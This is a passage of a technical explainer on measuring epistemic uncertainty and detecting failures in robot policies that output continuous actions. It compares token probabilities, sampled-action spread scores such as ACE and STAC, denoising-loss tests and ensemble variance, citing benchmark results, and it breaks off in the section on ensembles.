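# Estimating epistemic uncertainty in robot policies that output continuous actions

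## What is epistemic uncertainty in a robot policy, and why can token probabilities not supply it?

A robot policy is a function that takes in what a robot senses and returns its next movement. Many policies for handling objects are trained by imitation learning. People steer a robot through a task many times, a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands, and a neural network learns to reproduce the commands. If the robot later encounters a cup with an unfamiliar shape, the network still returns a command in the usual format, with no indication that it is a guess, and the robot carries it out.

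Researchers separate two kinds of uncertainty about such a command. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right. It comes from limited training data, and more of the right data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the correct action. If there are two equally good ways to grasp a mug, demonstrators will use both, and collecting more demonstrations will not remove the variation. High epistemic uncertainty is a reason to stop the robot or collect more demonstrations, but a choice between two good grasps is not.

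Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map camera images, robot state and a written instruction to actions. Developers usually start with a model pretrained on images and text and train it further on robot data. Most VLAs now predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and the robot executes some or all of it before the next query. For example, in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) ran SmolVLA, a small open VLA, in simulation. It predicted chunks of 50 actions, and the simulated robot executed 25 of them before each new query.

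### Three ways to output an action

OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, treats an action as a short piece of text. Each action has seven numbers: three for the movement of the robot's hand, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), the training procedure divides the range between each number's 1st and 99th percentiles in the data into 256 equal bins, then overwrites the 256 least-used tokens in the Llama language model's vocabulary with those bins. The network predicts seven tokens in sequence, as a language model predicts words, and learns from 970,000 robot episodes with the same cross-entropy loss. It assigns a probability to all 256 bins before selecting one, so probabilities for every part of the action are available without extra computation.

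This design is too slow for high-frequency control, which needs 25 to 50 or more actions per second. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured about four. Their variant, OpenVLA-OFT, replaces the token output with a regression head, an output layer that returns a single chunk of continuous actions in one pass. Training minimises the L1 loss, the average absolute difference between predicted and demonstrated actions. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks for one arm, the full method generated actions 26 times faster and raised average success from 76.5% to 97.1%, partly because it also used an extra camera and robot-state input.

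A narrower comparison in the same study changed only the output layer, with one-pass prediction and chunks already in place. Discrete tokens reached a success rate of 90.2%, the regression head 95.3%, and diffusion, a generative method closely related to flow matching, 95.4%. Giving up token probabilities therefore did not lower the success rate on this benchmark. Some policies still use tokens, however. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, also covers FAST, a scheme that compresses the chunk with a discrete cosine transform before turning it into tokens, and the π_0-FAST policy uses it.

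Flow matching, the third kind of output, turns random noise into an action chunk by following a learned velocity field, a function that gives how fast and in what direction a partly formed chunk should move. Römer and colleagues say the field has largely converged on this method. Physical Intelligence's π_0 and π_0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T and SmolVLA all use it. *π_0* (2024) adds an action expert to the language backbone. This separate set of weights generates the chunk and accounts for 300 million of the model's 3.3 billion parameters.

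Training works as follows. Take a demonstrated chunk $A$, draw Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size, pick a flow time $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise and at $\tau = 1$ it is the demonstration. In between it moves along a straight line with constant velocity $A - \varepsilon$. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the flow time and the observation $o$, and learns to predict that velocity:

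$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, o) - (A - \varepsilon)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

*π_RL* (2025) and *ACG* (2025) use the same mixture. The direction of time varies between papers; for example, *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) runs it from 1 down to 0.

At run time there is no demonstration to mix in. The policy draws fresh generation noise $A^0$ from a standard Gaussian and takes $N$ Euler steps of size $\delta = 1/N$:

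$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, o)$$

Each step refines the whole chunk and requires one evaluation of the action expert. The SmolVLA checkpoint in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) takes 10 steps, and the policies in *ACG* take 16.

A toy case shows why this procedure keeps alternative actions separate. Suppose the demonstrations for one observation contain the action +1 half the time and −1 the other half. Because the loss is a squared error, the best velocity at a point $x$ is an average over every demonstration that could have produced $x$. Römer and colleagues derive it as $(m - x)/(1-\tau)$, where $m = \tanh\left(\tau x/(1-\tau)^2\right)$ is the average of those demonstrated actions. At the start $m$ is 0, and the velocity points from the noise towards 0. As $\tau$ grows, a point on the positive side becomes far more likely to have come from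 +1, so $m$ approaches +1 and the action moves there. Noise above zero ends at +1 and noise below zero at −1, so repeated sampling recovers the even split. The regression head, by contrast, has the same L1 loss on these data for every output from −1 to +1, so it may return 0, an action that appears in none of the demonstrations.

### Why a likelihood would not be enough

For continuous actions, the obvious counterpart to a language model's token probabilities is the probability density of the chosen action chunk. A regression head does not define this density. L1 training can be interpreted as fitting a Laplace distribution centred on the output, but its width is the same for every observation. The density at the output is therefore also the same, whether or not the cup on the table is familiar.

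A flow-matching policy does define a density. Its logarithm is

$$\log p_\theta(A \mid o) = \log p_0(A^0) - \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, o)\, d\tau$$

where $A^0$ is the noise that leads to $A$, and the divergence $\nabla\!\cdot v_\theta$ measures how strongly the velocity field spreads or squeezes nearby points. The divergence is a sum of derivatives, one for each number in the chunk. A chunk of 50 seven-dimensional actions has 350 numbers, and an exact calculation differentiates the network once for each of them. Over ten flow steps that makes 3,500 differentiation passes for a single chunk. Random projections can estimate the sum more cheaply, at the price of noise. Römer and colleagues judge the divergence prohibitively expensive in high dimensions and build their own score so as to avoid it.

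Even if an exact likelihood were easy to compute, it would only describe how one trained network, with its weights $\theta$ fixed, distributes its outputs. Many other weight settings would have fitted the same demonstrations about as well. They tend to agree where demonstrations are plentiful and can disagree where they are scarce, but a single network's density does not measure that disagreement. The network can put nearly all its probability mass on one action in a scene unlike anything in its training data. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) cites earlier findings of this pattern, in which some VLAs ignored the instruction and confidently repeated memorised movements when the situations they met in use differed from those in training (distribution shift).

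### Splitting the variance

The Bayesian way to include the other weight settings is to treat $\theta$ as unknown. The posterior $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$ gives the plausibility of each setting after seeing the training data $\mathcal{D}$. Lee and Har write the variance of an action $a$ as two terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a \mid o, \mathcal{D}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid o, \theta)\right]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\left[\mathbb{E}(a \mid o, \theta)\right]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

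The aleatoric term is the spread of actions within each model, averaged over models. The epistemic term measures how much the models' average actions differ. Two small examples, each with two equally plausible models, show that either term can be the larger one.

| The two models | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each outputs +1 or −1 with equal chance | 1 | 0 | 1 |
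| One always outputs +1, the other always −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the upper row each model has mean 0 and variance 1, so the models agree completely and all the variance is within each model. In the lower row neither model varies, but their means are −1 and 1. The pooled actions look the same in both rows. A monitor with access to only one model would raise an alarm in the upper row, where the choice is free and harmless, but not in the lower row, where the data failed to determine the action.

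Römer and colleagues use a version of the decomposition based on entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is without reference to its mean:

$$I = H\left[p(a \mid o, \mathcal{D})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H\left[p(a \mid o, \theta)\right]\right]$$

For the table's two cases this gives 0 bits and 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, in line with the variances. But the two versions can give different results. If one model always outputs 0 and the other outputs +1 or −1 with equal probability, both means are 0, so the epistemic variance is 0. The entropy version gives 1 bit, because the models never output the same action. For policies that represent several distinct grasps, comparing mean actions can therefore miss real disagreement between models.

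Neither quantity can be computed exactly for a large network, because the posterior is over billions of weights. Researchers instead approximate the posterior with a few models and measure how much their predictions differ. A single set of token probabilities is only one sample of the inner term $p(a \mid o, \theta)$, taken at a single $\theta$.

### How token scores perform where they exist

Token scores might still be useful as warnings. A network that has seen too little data could happen to spread its probabilities more widely, and reading them takes no extra computation. Researchers test whether this happens using rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task, labeled as successes or failures. During each rollout they compute a failure score, a number meant to rise when failure is likely.

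Three metrics recur in these tests. AUROC is the probability that a random failed rollout scores higher than a random successful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm. It requires an alarm threshold, often set by conformal calibration on successful rollouts. Normalised detection time is the point of the first alarm as a fraction of the rollout's length, but conventions vary. *SAFE* (2025) counts a missed failure as 1, while Römer and colleagues average over detected failures only and divide by the length of the task's longest rollout, so the two papers' detection times are not directly comparable.

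*SAFE*, which proposes a detector trained on recorded rollouts, includes four token scores among its baselines. They use the probability $p_i$ of each generated token and the entropy $H_i$ of the distribution it came from, and take either the largest or the average value of $-\log p_i$ or of $H_i$ at each query. The highest value reached during the rollout then serves as the rollout's score. The test covered OpenVLA and π_0-FAST on LIBERO-10, the benchmark's ten long tasks, and gave these AUROC values:

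| Token score | OpenVLA, seen | OpenVLA, unseen | π_0-FAST, seen | π_0-FAST, unseen | Average, seen | Average, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest −log p | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Average −log p | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Largest entropy | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Average entropy | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

For OpenVLA, the scores are close to chance, and some are below it. π_0-FAST does somewhat better, with 0.69 at best. "Seen" and "unseen" refer to whether a task was used to train the other detectors in the study. Token scores need no such training, so a jump like the one from 0.47 to 0.63 probably reflects which tasks and rollouts fell on each side of the split. A difference that large is a concern for anyone who wants to rely on the score in a new kitchen.

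SmolVLA outputs no action tokens, so Römer and colleagues computed entropy and perplexity from its language backbone instead. The entropy is the average uncertainty of the backbone's next-token predictions over the input sequence of images, robot state and instruction. The perplexity measures how improbable the instruction's words are under the backbone's predictions. The researchers ranked the tasks in LIBERO-Long (also called LIBERO-10) by uncertainty and by success rate. On a scale where 1 means that success consistently falls as uncertainty rises, entropy scored 0.10 and perplexity −0.04, both within about one standard deviation of zero across three training seeds. A measure of disagreement between two copies of the policy reached 0.71 on the same tasks, so an uncertainty measure can track success on them.

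The backbone scores in this second result measure how predictable the input is, so the result is not evidence against action tokens themselves. An instruction in ordinary English can describe a task for which the robot has no demonstrations. A low AUROC also does not by itself prove that a score misses epistemic uncertainty, because robots can fail for reasons unrelated to missing data, such as a slippery object. The argument that token probabilities are the wrong quantity depends on the decomposition. The experiments indicate that they are also a weak practical substitute.

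### Attempts at repair

One approach keeps the token probabilities and adjusts them to match success rates. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) averaged the probabilities of the tokens selected for OpenVLA's seven action dimensions to get a confidence between 0 and 1. They mostly measured it before the robot's first movement. Their main metric was expected calibration error, which groups rollouts of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate.

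The first remedy uses a language model to generate 20 rewordings of the instruction, runs the policy on each and averages the confidences. This cut expected calibration error by more than 20% on average. On LIBERO-Spatial, whose tasks vary the layout of objects, the error fell from 0.088 to 0.052. Calibration error also differs by up to a factor of five between action dimensions, so the second remedy, action-wise Platt scaling, fits a separate correction curve to each dimension on a small set of labelled rollouts. In some settings, this lowered the error by over 20% compared with a single shared correction.

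These gains are real, but a well-calibrated predictor can still be nearly useless. Zollo and Zemel point out that always returning the overall success rate gives zero calibration error. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, gives a stricter comparison. With rewordings, the confidence before the first movement scored 0.145 on LIBERO-Spatial, 0.105 on LIBERO-Object and 0.197 on LIBERO-Goal, where lower is better. The policy's success rates on those suites were 82.8%, 88.0% and 75.8%, so a constant forecast at the success rate would score 0.142, 0.106 and 0.183. The confidence was therefore about as informative as the constant on the first two suites and worse on the third. It became more useful later in the task, when the gap in confidence between successful and failed attempts was generally widest around the middle and narrowed towards the end.

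*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to averaging over time. A successful rollout can contain harmless stretches of high entropy, while a failed one can have low entropy except for a brief spike around the mistake. Averaging over the whole rollout dilutes that spike. For OpenVLA, mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.845 on LIBERO-Spatial, 0.542 on LIBERO-Object, 0.641 on LIBERO-Goal and 0.468 on LIBERO-10. The LIBERO-10 figure is close to *SAFE*'s values of 0.45 and 0.50 for average entropy on the same suite, but the LIBERO-Spatial figure shows that token entropy can be informative on some tasks.

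The simplest change averages entropy within a sliding window and keeps the highest average, which raised the four values to 0.908, 0.765, 0.837 and 0.699. The window has to be fairly long, about 50 to 90 steps on LIBERO-10, and taking the single highest entropy value did worse than the plain mean. The full method also weights each moment by whether the commanded motion has just reversed direction, and weights the seven action dimensions separately. An automatic search tunes all of these settings on labelled rollouts. The full method reached 0.936, 0.793, 0.811 and 0.838.

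Much of the weakness in token scores comes from how researchers summarise them. Settings tuned on LIBERO-Spatial alone also transferred to the other three suites, with AUROCs of 0.780, 0.819 and 0.715, which speaks against simple overfitting. However, the motion weighting is justified on the grounds that reversals indicate trouble, yet the search gave reversals almost no weight on LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal. The score may also partly reflect rollout length, because a maximum over windows has more chances to be high in a long rollout, and failed attempts in simulation usually run until time expires. Tuning also requires recorded failures, which makes the method a small trained detector that takes entropy as its input. It can't be applied to a regression head or a flow-matching policy, because neither has action-token entropy.

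## What does the spread of repeatedly sampled actions measure?

A flow-matching policy has no token entropy, but its output depends on random noise, so the same observation can produce many different action chunks. A monitor can measure this spread by holding the observation and the weights fixed, drawing fresh noise $K$ times, running the flow steps for each draw and comparing the resulting chunks $A^{(1)},\dots,A^{(K)}$. The robot executes one of them, and the others are used only to measure the spread. The same procedure works for diffusion policies and for token policies that sample each token.

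In the variance decomposition, the spread of repeatedly sampled actions estimates $\mathrm{Var}(a \mid o, \theta)$ for a single $\theta$, which is one sample of the aleatoric term. Drawing more action chunks makes the estimate more precise but does not capture the epistemic term, because every chunk comes from the same network. Scores based on this spread still detect many failures.

### Scores from one batch of samples

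*SAFE* includes several such scores among its baselines. Total variance sums the variances of all the numbers in the chunk, which is the trace of the samples' covariance matrix. Cluster entropy adapts a method for language models that groups answers by meaning. It merges the closest groups of chunks until the remaining groups are further apart than a set distance, then takes the entropy of the group sizes. Ten chunks that fall into two groups of five give 1 bit, however far apart the groups are.

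Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, proposed action-chunk entropy (ACE) for the same reason. They argue that variance says little about uncertainty when a task has several valid solutions, because samples from different solutions lie far apart even if each solution is sharply defined. ACE first converts the sampled chunks into positions of the robot's hand in space. For each future step $i$ it divides the space into cells, counts the share $p_{i,c}$ of samples in each cell $c$, and adds up the entropies over the $H$ steps of the chunk:

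$$s_{\text{ACE}} = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\left(-\sum_{c} p_{i,c}\,\log_2 p_{i,c}\right)$$

The cell width along each axis is a fixed fraction of the range of positions seen in successful calibration rollouts. Treating the steps separately keeps the number of cells small, so filling them takes far fewer samples than filling a single histogram over whole chunks.

Suppose a policy samples eight chunks of two steps each, and only the hand's sideways position matters. Calibration positions cover 40 cm and the fraction is 0.1, so each cell is 4 cm wide. At the first step, all eight samples lie within 2 cm of each other, so they share a cell and contribute 0 bits. The table gives three possibilities for the second step.

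| Sideways positions at the second step (cm) | Variance (cm²) | ACE (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two grasps: −10, −10, −9, −9, 9, 9, 10, 10 | 90.5 | 1 |
| Scattered: −8, −6, −3, −1, 1, 3, 6, 8 | 27.5 | 2 |
| Concentrated: 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the first row, half the samples fall in the leftmost cell and half in the rightmost, which gives 1 bit. In the second row, two samples fall in each of four cells, which gives 2 bits. The choice between two grasps in the first row has more than three times the variance of the scatter in the second, but a lower ACE.

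But ACE reduces the influence of valid alternatives without eliminating it. Four equally good grasps would give 2 bits, the same as the scattered samples. A left-or-right choice that separates the samples for eight steps adds 1 bit at each step, for a total of 8. Dividing by the chunk length would give an average of 1 bit, but if the policy's chunk length is fixed, the score would still rank observations in the same order. Römer, Kobras and colleagues acknowledge that entropy can rise for a while in successful rollouts. Their full system, FIPER, therefore raises an alarm only if a separate detector also flags the observations as unusual.

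The third row has the lowest score on both measures, and it would have the same score if the cup were at 20 cm.

### Comparing successive chunks

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) measures how the samples change from one query to the next. Its method, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), uses the overlap between consecutive chunks. If a policy predicts $h$ actions and the robot executes $k$ of them before the next query, both chunks contain a prediction for the remaining $h-k$ steps. For example, SmolVLA predicts 50 actions and the robot executes 25, so the chunks overlap by 25. When the scene develops as it did in the demonstrations, the new predictions should resemble the old ones.

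STAC samples a batch of chunks at each query and measures the distance between the two batches over the overlap. One of its distances is the maximum mean discrepancy. With $x, x'$ drawn from the earlier batch and $y, y'$ from the later one, it is

$$\hat D = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,y)], \qquad \kappa(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\beta}$$

The kernel $\kappa$ is 1 for identical actions and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\beta$. Two other versions estimate a density from each batch and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the densities. In every version, the failure score is the sum of the distances since the start of the rollout.

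In the toy case with actions +1 and −1, the distance is 0 if both batches are split evenly between the two actions, although the variance is 1. If every sample is +1 at one query and −1 at the next, neither batch has any variance, but the distance is about 1.96 with $\beta = 1$. A policy that alternates between going left and right around an obstacle would produce the second pattern.

STAC also reacts to harmless changes. If the first batch is evenly split and the hand then moves towards the +1 side, so that every sample in the second batch is +1, the distance is about 0.49. Römer, Kobras and colleagues found that STAC typically assigns high uncertainty when the policy settles on one of several valid options.

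### What Sentinel detected and missed

Agia and colleagues built STAC into a monitor called Sentinel and tested it on diffusion policies. In the simulated Close Box task, two mobile robots fold in the three lids of a box. Resizing the box beyond the range in the demonstrations lowered the policy's success rate from 91% to 41%. Most failures were erratic, such as collisions with the box or its lids. In Cover Object, the robots place a cloth over a box. When the researchers moved the box to positions outside the demonstrations, the policy usually released the cloth too early, in a smooth and consistent movement.

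STAC can't reliably detect the second type of failure, because successive predictions agree. Sentinel therefore combines STAC with a vision-language model, which receives a video of the rollout, a description of the task and the elapsed time, and assesses whether the robot is still making progress. Sentinel raises an alarm if either monitor does.

| Monitor | Close Box: failures detected | Close Box: successes without alarm | Cover Object: failures detected | Cover Object: successes without alarm |
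|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of sampled chunks | 26% | 96% | 0% | 77% |
| STAC | 99% | 94% | 12% | 93% |
| Vision-language model | 77% | 91% | 85% | 93% |
| Sentinel (STAC and vision-language model) | 100% | 87% | 88% | 89% |

Across the tests where robots mostly failed in a consistent way, STAC alone detected 44% of failures and Sentinel detected 93%. In ten successful and ten failed rollouts of a real robot pushing a chair under a table, STAC detected eight of the failures and the variance of the samples detected six.

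The two monitors also work at different speeds. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable for a robot that has stalled but too slow for one about to hit something. The researchers queried the vision-language model only twice per rollout, since more frequent queries would cost more and leave less time for the scene to change between them. The vision-language results probably somewhat overstate how well models of the time performed, since the researchers compared three models and used the best one for each task. On Cover Object, GPT-4o raised an alarm in 95% of successful rollouts, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three prompts and a majority vote. These models date from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence of how newer models would perform.

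STAC's accuracy depends on how the scores are combined over time. On PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, Agia and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy above 90%. Römer, Kobras and colleagues reused the recorded rollouts but summed the scores over a sliding window instead of the whole rollout, and got 71%. They also averaged over a range of alarm thresholds and chose settings that favour early alarms, so the two results are not strictly comparable. But they found that accumulated scores detect failed rollouts late, mainly because those rollouts last longer and the sum keeps growing. Part of the accuracy originally reported for STAC may therefore come from the length of the failed rollouts.

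With sliding windows for both scores, the balanced accuracies on five tasks were:

| Task | Policy type | STAC | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting two blocks into boxes | Flow matching | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stacking blocks in any order | Flow matching | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| PushT | Diffusion | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real robot) | Diffusion | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Pushing a chair (real robot) | Diffusion | 0.88 | 0.80 |
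| Average | | 0.68 | 0.74 |

ACE also raised alarms earlier, on average at 25% of the maximum rollout length, compared with 42% for STAC. As expected from its design, ACE did better on the sorting, stacking and rope tasks, which have many valid solutions. STAC did better on the chair task, but each real-robot task had only 20 test rollouts.

### Re-noising a generated chunk

*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) instead tests whether a chunk fits what the network learned. The method is designed for interactive imitation learning, in which a robot asks a human expert to take over when it is uncertain and the expert's corrections become new training data. After a diffusion policy generates a chunk, the method adds fresh noise to it and computes the ordinary training loss, as if the chunk were a demonstration. It averages this loss over 512 random combinations of noise and noise level. The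 robot asks for help if this average exceeds a high percentile of the losses on the training data, usually the 99th, for one or two queries in a row.

The denoising loss is meant to tolerate valid alternatives. A network trained on both clockwise and anticlockwise paths around an obstacle can remove noise from either, so an action chunk that follows one of these paths should have a fairly low loss even where the sampled actions diverge.

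Lee and colleagues tested this by training the robot to push a T-shaped block, using either one simulated expert or two that preferred to rotate the block in opposite directions. With one expert, the method asked for help in 83% of failed rollouts and refrained in 92% of successful ones. With two, it asked for help in every failed rollout but refrained in only 52% of successful ones. A score based on the variance across five separately trained policies detected only 29% of failures with two experts, because its threshold came from training data that already contained high variance, so failures no longer stood out.

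The increase in false alarms with two experts may partly reflect a lower threshold, at the 90th percentile. But the loss also has an aleatoric part, because a heavily noised chunk could have come from either direction of rotation. Even the best possible prediction is then an average with some unavoidable error.

The flow-matching version of the loss also shows why the method can miss a confident error. Suppose the network sends all noise to one wrong chunk $A^*$ along straight lines. Its velocity at any point $x$ is then $(A^* - x)/(1-\tau)$. Mixing $A^*$ with new noise gives $x = \tau A^* + (1-\tau)\varepsilon$, and substituting this into the velocity gives $A^* - \varepsilon$, which is the training target. The loss is therefore zero even though the action is wrong. Because the test only compares the network with itself, it can detect an error only if the network's predictions at different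 noise levels are inconsistent.

Agia and colleagues included a similar loss among their baselines. On Close Box it classified 94% of rollouts correctly, close to STAC's 96%, but on PushT it stayed below 90% balanced accuracy. Römer, Kobras and colleagues note that the diffusion loss doesn't carry over directly to flow matching. The flow-matching loss is an obvious substitute, but these experiments all used diffusion policies.

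### Why an aleatoric quantity predicts failures

The argument against reading the spread of sampled actions as epistemic uncertainty is that spread increases when there are two good ways to grasp an object, but not when the policy is confidently wrong. Agia and colleagues write that the variance of a policy's samples "does not quantify epistemic model uncertainty". In the Cover Object task, the box was outside the range of the demonstrations and the policy nearly always failed, yet the variance detected none of the failures.

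The argument for using the spread to estimate epistemic uncertainty is that it tends to grow away from the training data. Near the demonstrations, training shapes the velocity field so that it carries noise to one of a few sensible action chunks. For an unfamiliar observation, no demonstration constrains the field, so different noise draws can lead to very different chunks. The spread then results from missing data, even though it is formally the variance within one model. It does not always grow, however, because the same lack of data can also make the policy produce a single memorised movement.

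*SAFE*'s experiments fit this account. The researchers drew ten samples per query and computed AUROC on tasks they had not used to tune the scores. The last column uses a reimplementation of π_0 in SimplerEnv, a simulator that reproduces scenes from real robot datasets.

| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π_0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | π_0, LIBERO-10 | π_0, SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
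| Variance of hand movement only | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Variance of gripper command only | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| STAC | n/a | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

On LIBERO-10, the type of failure is a better explanation for these values than rollout length. When π_0-FAST failed, its actions typically became unstable and the arm moved into strange positions, and all five scores reached at least 0.74. OpenVLA usually froze or trembled around one position when it failed, and its scores were much lower. Rollout length can't explain these values because the researchers cut all rollouts of a task to the length of its shortest one before scoring them.

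For π_0 on LIBERO-10, nearly all the useful signal comes from the gripper. The gripper's variance alone does as well as the total variance, while the variance of the hand's movement is close to chance. The signal appears to be disagreement among the sampled actions about whether to open or close the gripper. STAC's 0.48 on the same policy may be partly due to the small batch, since Agia and colleagues used 256 samples for tasks with many valid solutions and 32 for the others.

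The sampling scores also did better than token probabilities on the same benchmark. For π_0-FAST, the four token scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.69 on unseen tasks. Both kinds of score are computed from the output of one network with fixed weights, so the improvement can't come from including other plausible models. A likely reason is that variance measures how far apart the actions are, while token entropy doesn't depend on distance. Entropy can be the same whether the likely positions are next to each other or at opposite ends of the table.

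A high AUROC also doesn't show whether the spread came before or after the failure. Once a robot has dropped a pot, it faces a scene that few demonstrations contain, so its samples may scatter. The score then correctly marks the rollout as failed, but too late to prevent the failure. Agia and colleagues say their monitor detects failures as they occur, not before. On the resized boxes, STAC raised its alarm an average of 14.7 seconds into a 24-second rollout.

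### Cost and structural limits

Sampling takes little time for small policies, which can generate a large batch in parallel on one graphics processor. It takes longer for VLAs. *SAFE* reports that generating ten samples instead of one on an NVIDIA RTX 3090 slowed π_0 by a factor of 1.52 and π_0-FAST by a factor of 2.21, even with optimised parallel code. The paper describes this as too slow for real-time control and tests the sampling scores only in simulation. This seems somewhat strict for π_0, since a robot could start executing the first chunk while the processor generates the rest, although any alarm would come slightly later. *SAFE* does not time batches of 256, the size that Agia and colleagues used for PushT and the chair.

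STAC also requires consecutive chunks to overlap. If the robot executes the whole chunk before the next query ($k = h$), there is nothing to compare. OpenVLA predicts only one action at a time, so it has no STAC value in the table. Replanning more often creates an overlap, but STAC detects fewer failures when the intervals between queries are very short. On PushT, with chunks of 16 actions, it detected 95% of failures when the robot executed eight actions per query, 78% with four and 61% with two. Agia and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the scene changes within two steps.

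A regression head's output doesn't depend on noise, so with fixed weights and the same observation every sample is identical, and total variance, cluster entropy and ACE are zero in every scene. A monitor can still compare predictions over time if chunks overlap. *SAFE* also tested a version of STAC that compares one chunk per query with the previous one, and its AUROC on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks was 0.81 for π_0-FAST and 0.69 for π_0. Both policies sample their actions, so these results don't show how well the comparison would work for a regression head. To get any spread from a single observation, a monitor for a regression head has to vary something other than the noise, such as the weights.

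## How do ensembles reveal what a policy does not know?

The most direct way to vary the weights is to train the policy more than once. The members of a deep ensemble share an architecture and a training set, but each starts from different random weights and processes the examples in a different order. Training makes them agree in situations that the demonstrations cover, but elsewhere their predictions can differ. Researchers were already using ensembles to improve accuracy when *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) presented them as a simpler way to measure uncertainty than the Bayesian methods of the time.

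Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, illustrated the effect with a wavy curve sampled at eight points. They trained ten networks on those points and compared the spread of the predictions with the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a statistical model with an exact formula for its posterior. The spread looked similar to the Gaussian process's uncertainty, which is near zero at the training points and larger away from them.

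### Variance of predicted actions

For a policy with a regression head, an ensemble score is easy to compute. If $M$ members predict the actions $a_1,\dots,a_M$ for the same observation, their mean and variance are

$$\bar a = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert a_m - \bar a\rVert^2$$

Each member always returns the same action for the same observation, so there is no variance within a member. Therefore, $\sigma^2$ estimates only the epistemic term of the variance decomposition.

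Roboticists have used this variance since at least 2018 to decide when a learning robot should hand control to an expert. They do this in DAgger, a form of interactive imitation learning in which a partly trained policy, the novice, controls the robot some of the time, while the expert supplies the correct action for every state the robot reaches. Letting the novice act produces data from states the expert would never visit, but it can also lead to accidents.

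EnsembleDAgger lets the novice act only when its mean action is close to the expert's and the ensemble variance, which Menda and colleagues call doubt, is below a threshold. They tested each condition separately on a simulated inverted pendulum, with thresholds that let the novice act in the same fraction of all states. The variance condition gave the novice control near states in the training data. The condition on distance from the expert's action also gave it control in scattered, often dangerous states where the two agreed by chance. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the variance condition produced a better novice for the same loss in the joint performance of novice and expert. A deployed robot has no expert action to compare with, so it must rely on the variance.

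The method assumes that unfamiliar states are the dangerous ones and that the expert mostly has one way of doing things. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) addressed the first assumption in *ThriftyDAgger*, arguing that a robot can also fail in a familiar state that requires precision, such as when a ring is wedged against the peg it should slide over. Their method measures novelty as the variance across five policies' actions and adds a network that estimates the probability of completing the task. The robot requests help if either signal crosses its threshold. The thresholds adapt during training so that each is crossed in about 1% of time steps.

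In a simulated task of placing a ring over a peg, the resulting policy succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help. Removing either signal during training reduced this to 49. However, the full method also collected the most human data, so more corrections could account for part of the gain. It used 6,840 human actions, including the initial demonstrations, compared with 5,242 without the novelty signal and 3,623 without the risk estimate. Low ensemble variance indicates only that the members agree, and a robot can fail at a difficult grasp even when every member predicts nearly the same action.

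The basic variance rule remains in use. *CubeDAgger* (2025), for example, takes EnsembleDAgger as its baseline.

### In what sense an ensemble approximates a posterior

A Bayesian posterior depends on the training data and on prior assumptions about the weights, not on the order in which an optimiser processes the examples. It is therefore not obvious why changing that order should produce anything like samples from the posterior. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) partly explains this for classifiers, using mutual information, the entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty.

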